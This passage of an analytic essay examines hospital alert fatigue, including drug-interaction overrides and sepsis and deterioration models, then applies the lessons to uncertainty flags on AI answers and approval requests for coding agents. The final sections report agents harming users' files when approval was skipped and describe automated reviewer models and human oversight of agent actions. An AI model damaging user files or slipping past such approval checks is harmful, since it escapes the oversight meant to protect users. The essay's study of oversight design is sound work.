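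Taken literally, this would justify hiding all the alerts, including the one about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the opening example. Chazard and colleagues claim only that pharmacology shouldn't be the sole basis for showing an alert, not that it is wrong. But doctors who know about an interaction may lower the dose or test the patient more often, which would make a dangerous combination look safe. The comparison may also have been uneven. The researchers counted abnormal tests over the whole course of treatment for patients who took the anticoagulant alone, but only around the days when patients took both drugs for the other group. This may have given patients on the anticoagulant alone more time to have an abnormal test.

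*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting overrides by cause to avoid suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct recommendations because they are hard to carry out. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a heart-failure drug because they have never started a patient on it, a simple model would treat the recommendation as bad. Under the proposal, the software would estimate each clinician's skill in the area and give more weight to skilled clinicians' choices. Overrides caused by lack of time or staff would be discarded, and those based on private knowledge of the patient would be used to improve the patient data.

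Employees of a company, Altitude, proposed the framework and have yet to publish a test of it. It also doesn't deal well with alert fatigue. None of its five categories covers a clinician who closes an alert without reading it, and if an experienced doctor did so, the framework would give her override extra weight because of her skill. The software would also have to infer the cause of each override from patterns of behaviour, since clinicians don't label their overrides.

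Clinicians' comments could help with that. Chaparro and colleagues learned a lot from the reasons that doctors typed, but reading them took considerable work. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using a large language model to summarise such comments. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) reports on ChatGPT's suggestions for improving the logic of seven Vanderbilt alerts. Reviewers found the suggestions relevant but only moderately useful, and would have adopted few of them unchanged. In neither case does a language model decide what clinicians see. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), researchers studying language models had not yet tried to use an individual patient's data to decide which alerts to suppress.

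A system can also ignore how doctors respond to alerts and instead flag prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes a system of this kind, tested by Segal and colleagues, as accurate and says it produced few alerts. Such a system can't learn to hide warnings that tired doctors dismiss, but it may miss a mistake that most doctors make, because that mistake isn't unusual.

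*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports on MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the old rules, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure must refer to changes per alert, because the total could have risen eightfold only if no more than about one in 800 of the old alerts had led to a change. For example, if 1,000 old alerts led to 50 changes, the new system would produce about 10 alerts and 4 changes. Many of the 46 lost changes may have been unimportant, but the comparison doesn't show that. The new system may also catch errors that the old rules missed. In a study at two Boston hospitals, the hospitals' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

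### Whether attention recovers

Most of this research measures alert volume. Chaparro and colleagues also checked two kinds of care that the changes might have harmed, but they did not measure whether clinicians responded better to the remaining valid alerts. Liu and colleagues worked from old records, so they could not measure clinicians' behaviour or harm.

In Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*, Indiana University Health says that alerts are now rare enough for clinicians to pay attention to them, and that clinicians spend longer reading them. This is plausible, but the account comes from the organisation that made the cuts, and it includes no measure of how many valid alerts clinicians heeded before or after the cuts.

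Brigham and Women's came closest to testing this when it stopped showing its mildest interaction alerts automatically. Acceptance of moderate alerts then rose by 2.3 points, which is a relative rise of about 30% if acceptance started near 7.5%. The invented hospital needs a relative rise of only 11% to break even. However, nobody checked whether the extra accepted alerts were valid, or how many of the removed alerts were. Acceptance was also very low at the Baltimore hospital, even though it had limited its interaction alerts to severe ones.

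How much a hospital gains probably depends on which alerts it removes. Hiding alerts that reach the wrong people has almost no downside, so it is worthwhile even if clinicians' attention barely improves. A filter that hides half of all drug warnings needs much better evidence.

### Why hospitals keep bad alerts

People who remove an alert expose themselves to blame. In the invented hospital, suppose the lighter load leads clinicians to heed 80% of the 135 remaining valid alerts. They catch 108 errors instead of 100, so patients are better off overall. But if one of the 15 patients whose valid alert was removed has a serious bleed, the hospital can identify the missing warning and the committee that removed it. Nobody can identify the patients who escaped injury because a doctor was less tired of alerts. If the committee had kept all 1,000 alerts and a doctor had closed the vital one, people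 would probably have blamed the doctor.

Fear of lawsuits makes this worse, because it gives hospitals a reason to keep alerts, just as it gives suppliers a reason to include them. Laws and regulations also make some alerts harder to remove. Vanderbilt's committee considered hiding an alert about naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, when a patient was only renewing a prescription. Opinions were mixed, and the hospital kept the alert because Tennessee law strongly encourages doctors to prescribe naloxone. At Nationwide Children's, four of the five most frequent alerts existed for compliance or for the Meaningful Use programme.

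Old rules also tend to have no owner. A department asks for an alert, an analyst builds it, and years later both may have forgotten why it exists. Nationwide Children's responded by sending all requests through a team of one physician and two software analysts. Anyone who wants a new interruptive alert must now supply data showing the need for it and a plan for monitoring its effects. This makes it harder to add alerts, but someone still has to review the old ones. In *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020) offer guidance based on four health systems and note that the United States has no comprehensive plan for dealing with alert fatigue.

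Reviewing alerts also takes staff time that many hospitals don't have. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* points out that the well-known programmes rely on standing committees and many hours of analysts' work. It describes a smaller effort, in which one nurse specialising in information systems and a small support team focused on a few frequent alerts.

Excessive warnings carry legal risk too, which weakens the legal argument for keeping every alert. A patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital hid the one important warning among hundreds that its staff were known to ignore, and could use the hospital's own override logs as evidence. Keeping every alert could also hurt the doctor, since the log would show that she closed a correct warning but not that she had closed forty useless ones that day. The Leapfrog Group, which evaluates American hospitals, now includes alert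 fatigue in its test of their ordering software, so excessive warnings may also damage a hospital's reputation.

This argument doesn't make removal legally safe, because a jury may still find a missing warning easier to understand than one that was overlooked among many others. But a hospital can strengthen its position by recording why it removed each alert, what evidence it used and how it checked for harm afterwards. It could then defend a considered decision, whereas a hospital that had never reviewed its supplier's default settings would have to explain why.

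## Alerts from predictive models

While hospitals try to cut their drug alerts, many are adding alerts from models that predict which patients will get worse. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the current version of one sepsis model, according to its maker's count (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The first version of that model did badly, but some other systems may have saved lives. The models' accuracy seems to explain only part of the difference.

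### From a rule to a risk

A risk-score alert warns of something that may never happen, such as sepsis or a cardiac arrest, whereas an interaction alert responds to a doctor ordering two drugs that are unsafe together. The model scores each patient, often every 15 minutes. The score is either the probability of the event or a number that rises with that probability. The hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert, which largely determines how many alerts its staff get. Like the kidney pop-ups at Yale, these alerts often don't recommend a treatment, and they leave the clinician to work out what is wrong.

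Alerts from predictive models are also harder to check. A doctor who doubts a drug interaction alert can look at the patient's medicines in seconds, but if she doubts a model's score of 65, she has to reread the chart or go and see the patient. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, having another task led people to ignore more alarms, and clinicians on a ward nearly always have another task.

It is also less clear what makes such an alert valid. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of needing intensive care. About 80 won't need it, and a researcher will count those 80 alerts as false, although the estimate was right for all 100 patients. If doctors respond early and keep some of the other 20 out of intensive care, even more alerts will look false. But an alert about a patient the doctor is already treating counts as true, even though she learns nothing from it.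 The positive predictive values in this research therefore measure how often the event followed an alert, not how often the patient's care needed to change.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, old and new

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of the cases, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Its specificity was 83%, so in every 1,000 hospitalisations it would have flagged about 23 of the 70 with sepsis and about 158 of the 930 without, or about 18% of the total. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

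Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. The right threshold does depend on who gets the alert, because a needless visit is less of a burden for a team whose job is to assess sick patients than for a nurse who has to leave other patients. But a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, so it couldn't have fixed the model.

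Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

More seriously, the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a blood culture. These figures look like AUCs, although the commentary treats them as shares of patients identified. If they are AUCs, 53% is barely better than guessing. The commentary also reports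 that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that a hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table's figures for the share of encounters flagged are derived from other figures in their study.

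| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. However, a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 detected 60% of the cases, so MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would have detected fewer there.

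The 60% also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Without a blood count, the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no useful warning for any of them, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Clinicians could see the new model's alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

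### One patient, many alerts

A patient who gets a new score every 15 minutes can cross the threshold many times. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They ran the new Epic model silently during 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, so its alerts couldn't influence care.

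With each hospitalisation counted once, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one. In repeated tests of whether a high score preceded sepsis within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. The hospitals hadn't tuned the model to their own patients, which probably made both results worse. The 4% figure is closer to what a clinician would see if the software alerted her at every high score.

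Hospitals often avoid this by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. More seriously, Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUC fell to 0.53 with an eight-hour mute. They think patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which then mutes the alert when it is most needed. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores were high enough for an alert, compared with less than 3% later.

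The figure of 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm if the first alert prompts a nurse to watch the patient closely, since she then has less need of another. But if she dismisses the first alert as a mistake, the patient may develop sepsis while no further alerts are sent.

### An alert that asks for a judgement

Johns Hopkins introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for sepsis at five hospitals. After an alert, clinicians could open a page in the record and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that the version at one hospital alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians had asked for this.

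Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this response. Only about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis by criteria that the researchers applied afterwards, about the same share as for the new Epic model in Oregon and at Emory. TREWS caught more of the cases, but the comparison is rough, because the studies defined sepsis differently and alerting after organ dysfunction appears is easier than predicting it.

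*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, gives the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis, all of whom had TREWS alerts. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But clinicians were not assigned to confirm alerts promptly. At Johns Hopkins, they more often dismissed alerts about septic patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways, and alerts that appeared in the evening or at night. Such patients may be more likely to die even if their alerts are confirmed promptly. Because every patient had an alert, the comparison also can't show how many would have died without TREWS.

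### A colour instead of an interruption

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) shows a coloured risk level in the patient's record without interrupting anyone. Its model looks for signs of worry in how nurses document their work, since a worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely look at these notes, even though a nurse's concern can be a good reason to act before the patient's vital signs change.

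CONCERN also has the best evidence of the three systems, because researchers randomly assigned hospital units to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. Patients in the units that used CONCERN also had shorter stays.

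A fall of about two-fifths is surprisingly large for a coloured marker, and chance differences between the units could account for some of it, since there were far fewer units than patients. Still, the trial is good evidence that a warning can be useful without interrupting anyone. Passive reminders about blood tests had no effect in the study by Lo and colleagues, perhaps because they contained little that doctors didn't already know, whereas CONCERN alerts doctors to a colleague's worry that they might otherwise have missed.

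The trial doesn't show that avoiding interruptions caused the benefit, because it didn't compare the coloured display with a pop-up from the same model.

### A message to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of suddenly getting much worse. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software combines 31 pieces of information, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and puts patients in a green, yellow or red band. A score above 60 is red and triggers a message to the phones of the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who assess patients on ordinary wards. The software sends no message if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the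 past six hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the message gives the main reason for the alert.

Nahass and colleagues compared 23,132 high-risk patients treated before and after 11 of the network's hospitals introduced the system. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% and the share of hospital stays in which staff called the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

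The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The later patients therefore seem to have been at somewhat lower risk, and adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. A change in record-keeping could also have affected the result, because the index uses nurses' assessments. If training led nurses to record more warning signs, more patients with milder problems might have scored above 60. Average mortality in the high-risk group would then have fallen even if care had not improved.

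The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds of death, starting from a mortality of 23.1%, lowers mortality by about 3.3 percentage points. If the extra team calls accounted for the whole fall, they would have prevented roughly one death for every four additional stays with a call. Teams may also have reached some patients sooner, but this would still be a remarkably large benefit. The researchers attribute the lower mortality to several changes together, including staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts.

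A smaller before-and-after study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, found a similar fall, from 22.0% to 17.3%, among patients who triggered notifications. There were only 669 such patients, so the difference could have been due to chance.

### Matching the threshold to the recipient

TREWS interrupts the patient's clinician to request a judgement, and the New Jersey system interrupts a response team to request an assessment. An accurate alert can fail if it goes to someone else. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one hospital. The alerts were highly specific for patients who went on to intensive care or died, but sending them to the nurse manager made no difference to either outcome. A nurse manager may have been able to do little except pass the warning on.

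The recipient's available time also limits how low the threshold can be. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day and each alert leads to a 20-minute assessment. If the software flags 19% of patients, as at Michigan, the assessments take over six hours a day, even if each patient triggers only one alert. At MetroHealth's 5%, they take less than two hours. A dedicated team could manage six hours of assessments a day, but doctors who had to fit them around their other work might start closing alerts unread.

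Suppression rules work best when they depend on what staff have already done. The New Jersey system holds back its message after a rapid response, when a critical care team has just assessed the patient. That is safer than muting all further alerts for eight hours whether or not anyone responded to the first. But a recent sepsis alert also blocks the message, so a patient whose sepsis alert nobody noticed could get worse for up to six hours without the system notifying the team.

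CONCERN is an exception to this pattern because it has no single recipient and never interrupts, so there are no repeat interruptions to suppress. Not every useful warning needs a dedicated team.

### Separating the alert from everything else

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* deals with confounding better than the before-and-after studies. It covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a high deterioration-index score alerted nurses and physicians and started a joint response routine. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be nearly equally ill, so a sharp difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response to it.

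The intervention reduced the risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the system was working. The number of calls therefore can't show which system is better. The result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, and it doesn't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the routine that came with it.

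*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis models, only three of which examined patients' outcomes or treatment after hospitals began using the alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care.

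None of these studies isolates the effect of alert burden. The closest evidence comes from Johns Hopkins, where clinicians were less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but more likely to if they had recently evaluated another one. The first result could be because busy days bring more alerts and leave less time for each, and the second because some clinicians like the system more than others.

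A version of the ward trial proposed earlier could measure the effect of alert burden directly. All wards would use the same model, but some would have a low alert threshold and others a high one. Researchers would compare how quickly clinicians reached patients whose first score was already above the high threshold, because other patients would have triggered an earlier alert on the low-threshold wards.

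## What hospital alerts can teach about uncertainty flags in AI systems

Developers of an AI assistant must decide how likely an error has to be before the user gets a warning, which is much the same choice a hospital makes with a sepsis model. Attaching a warning to every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check, while warning rarely leaves some wrong answers unmarked. Hospitals have long experience of warning too often, but AI assistants differ from prescribing software in several ways that limit how much of that experience applies.

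### The forms a warning can take

An uncertainty flag is a mark, score or phrase indicating that a particular output may be wrong. A caveat is a general warning that appears whether or not the output is likely to be wrong, such as a notice under every answer that the assistant can make mistakes. "Consult a doctor" is a caveat if it ends every medical answer, but a flag if it appears only when the model is likely to be wrong.

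Flags on answers come in several forms. A verbal hedge is part of the answer, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A confidence score or label appears beside the answer, as a percentage or as "high" or "low". Highlighting marks particular passages, so the user can check one doubtful date without checking the whole page.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, also ask users for approval. The agent stops until the user allows or refuses a proposed action, so the request is an interruptive alert in the hospital sense, whereas hedges, scores and highlights are passive. The type of action usually triggers the request, rather than an estimate that this particular action is a mistake, so the request is not strictly an uncertainty flag. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval for anything outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer.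 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes these actions as often mundane, such as an ordinary network call.

### How people respond to a few flags

Wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers that began "I am not confident, maybe it's", 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of those that began "I believe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. The results show how people interpret the phrases, but not whether hedges help them find wrong answers.

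Hedges had a much smaller effect when people had full answers and could look things up. In September 2023, 404 American crowd workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Just over a quarter had no AI help. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

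| | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They raised accuracy almost to the level of people with no AI. But the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra distrust would have helped.

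The hedges also appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7% correct) and unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges therefore seem to have worked as a general caveat, making people warier of the whole system.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested other kinds of indicator on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer carried a confidence label, a more prominent label in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for its sources, the icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or no indicator.

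On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, so a low-confidence mark lowered an answer's rating by only 0.15 of a point. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15 of a point, so people were not good at spotting errors for themselves, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

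After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. This is only weak evidence against flags, because people need them only before they know whether an answer is right. However, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence mark (0.57 of a point on average) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41). A developer who overstates the model's confidence may therefore lose more of users' trust later.

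In the experiment, the right and wrong answers about the drug's dose both ended with a typical medical disclaimer advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Because it appeared in both answers, the disclaimer couldn't have helped anyone tell which dose was right. People rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others, but the topic may explain this, and Warren and colleagues did not test a version without the disclaimer.

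### What people think confidence means

Part of the problem may be that people don't agree on what a confidence score measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A score of 85% would give her a reason to check less, even though it implies that about one answer in seven is wrong.

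In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, and people more often searched online or looked at the sources. Of the 1,000 users, 14 said they always checked and 39 said they never did, though people may overstate how often they check.

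Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Rejecting a right answer because it is highlighted is the same kind of mistake doctors make when they follow an invalid alert.

These experiments lasted one session, and none exposed people to more than a few flags, so they can't show whether people would respond to the hundredth flag as they did to the first. The response to UCLA's depression alert, for example, held steady for 16 months before it began to fall. Logs of real conversations don't easily answer this question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such logs record what users write next but reveal little about what users believe or decide.

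### Approving an agent's actions again and again

Approval requests provide better evidence about repetition, because users get many of them and the software can log every response. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users and types of request, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful.

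A high approval rate has the same weakness as a high override rate, because most of the requests may be harmless. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from inside OpenAI in which Codex took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second AI model reviewed those 720 instead and rejected seven. If it was right each time, a perfectly careful user would have approved about 99% of the requests. The reviewing model missed about a tenth of harmful actions in one of OpenAI's tests, but a similar miss rate here would mean only about one more refusal, which would hardly change the figure.

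By that standard, Claude Code's users refused requests about three times as often as they needed to. The comparison is rough because the products and users differ, but it shows that a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of fatigue. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. But they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach.

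Anthropic tested whether people were paying attention to approval requests in a way that would be hard to do in a hospital. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and once in each session it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Refusing was always the right response, so this rate directly measures how often people heeded a valid warning.

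The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Because the refusal rate was low even early on, fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, though some testers may have arrived with the habit of approving everything.

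The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also defending a commercial decision. In August 2026 it made an automated check called auto mode the default for many users, and it reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% figure could still be right, but an independent test on people's own work could produce a quite different one.

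### Turning the requests off

Hospital doctors usually can't switch off alerts they dislike, but users of AI agents can often switch off requests for approval. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips approval or chosen not to see further requests for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including a few of the 80, the request showed a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

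Such reports show that some people respond to too many requests by removing all of them, including the valid ones. They can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. The junior doctors in Australia gave similar explanations. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

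People who approve more of an AI agent's actions aren't always being careless. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Perhaps they now watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, which could be a better use of their attention. The increase in interruptions seems modest, though, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

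*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the projects had not simply become more lenient. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, so improvements in the AI models are a less likely explanation.

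This fits desensitisation, but it could also reflect learning. Reviewers may have learned which kinds of agent-written code were usually sound and stopped commenting on them. The proposed code changes stayed about the same size, but a short change can be harder to review than a long one. To tell desensitisation from learning, researchers would have to check whether the experienced reviewers approved more faulty code. Reviewing code also differs from responding to a flag, because nothing marks one piece of code as more doubtful than another.

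### How the cases compare

| | Drug interaction alerts | Flags on AI answers | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that need action | 9% in the Swedish study | Depends on the model, question and threshold | About 1% in OpenAI's example |
| Work needed to check | Usually a look at the chart | Often a separate search | Little for a simple command, much more for a script |
| Response | Often compulsory and logged | Usually neither | Compulsory unless the user turns requests off |
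| Recipient | A trained prescriber | Anyone | Mostly software developers |
| Trigger | A rule about the drugs | Ideally, the chance that this answer is wrong | The type of action |

Approval requests are the closest match to interaction alerts. Both interrupt people, usually over something harmless, and both depend on a general rule that ignores most of the circumstances. Hospital evidence about interruptions and repeated alerts should therefore apply fairly well to approval requests.

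A hedge or a confidence label is more like a passive notice. It takes little effort to read because it doesn't require a click, but the reader can also overlook it. If CONCERN's coloured marker worked because it gave doctors new information, a low-confidence mark should likewise help most when it gives users information they couldn't have guessed from the question.

The recipient's expertise matters in two ways. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose usually doesn't already know what they would learn from a valid flag, so they have more to gain from it than a doctor who has seen the same alert many times. But they are also less able to check the answer, and in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, unreliable alarms did the most damage when people couldn't check them.

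Fatigue is also harder to detect when users don't have to respond to a flag. A hospital can see from its logs that doctors override an alert 90% of the time, but if users stop reading an assistant's hedges, the developer may see no change.

The most important difference between hospital alerts and uncertainty flags is how closely they must match actual errors to be useful. A drug interaction alert can be useful even if it is usually unnecessary, because it identifies a specific danger the doctor can look for. A low-confidence flag often gives no reason, so its value depends almost entirely on whether flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones.

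### Flagging every answer or only some

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning and users check 100 of them at random, they find 5 errors on average.

Now suppose the assistant flags only 100 answers, of which 35 are wrong. Its flags have a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 35%. If users check only flagged answers, and recognize every wrong answer they check, the number of errors they find is 35 times the share of flags they check. They find more errors than before if they check more than 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%, of the flags.

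| Share of flags checked | Answers checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 14% | 14 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 35 |

For the same 100 checks, users find seven times as many errors as they did with a warning on every answer. But 15 wrong answers have no flag, so users who check only flagged answers will miss them. A careful user who used to check 80% of all answers found 40 errors on average, but she can find at most 35 if she now checks only the flagged ones. Hospitals have the same problem when they remove valid alerts along with invalid ones.

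Users may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is right, much as a doctor might look nothing up because no alert appeared. Researchers who study warning labels on false news call this the implied truth effect. Some extra trust is reasonable if the flags are good. In the example, only 15 of the 900 unflagged answers are wrong, or 1.7%, compared with 5% of all answers. But if the assistant placed its 100 flags at random, about 45 of the 900 unflagged answers would be wrong, which is still 5%, so any extra trust would be a mistake.

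The medical questions from 2023 are a weak test of this because the hedges were random. When the AI used impersonal hedges on some answers, people agreed with 84.7% of its unhedged answers. When it used first-person hedges, they agreed with 79.5%, and when it never hedged, they agreed with 80.9%. These results show no consistent sign that unhedged answers gained trust, but eight questions may be too few for people to start treating a missing hedge as reassurance.

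The developer could reduce the number of unmarked errors by flagging more answers, but users might then do more work and find fewer errors. Suppose the assistant flags 300 answers instead of 100, including 45 of the 50 wrong ones, but the extra flags lead users to check only 30% of flagged answers instead of 50%. Users then check 90 answers and find 13.5 errors, whereas with 100 flags they checked 50 answers and found 17.5.

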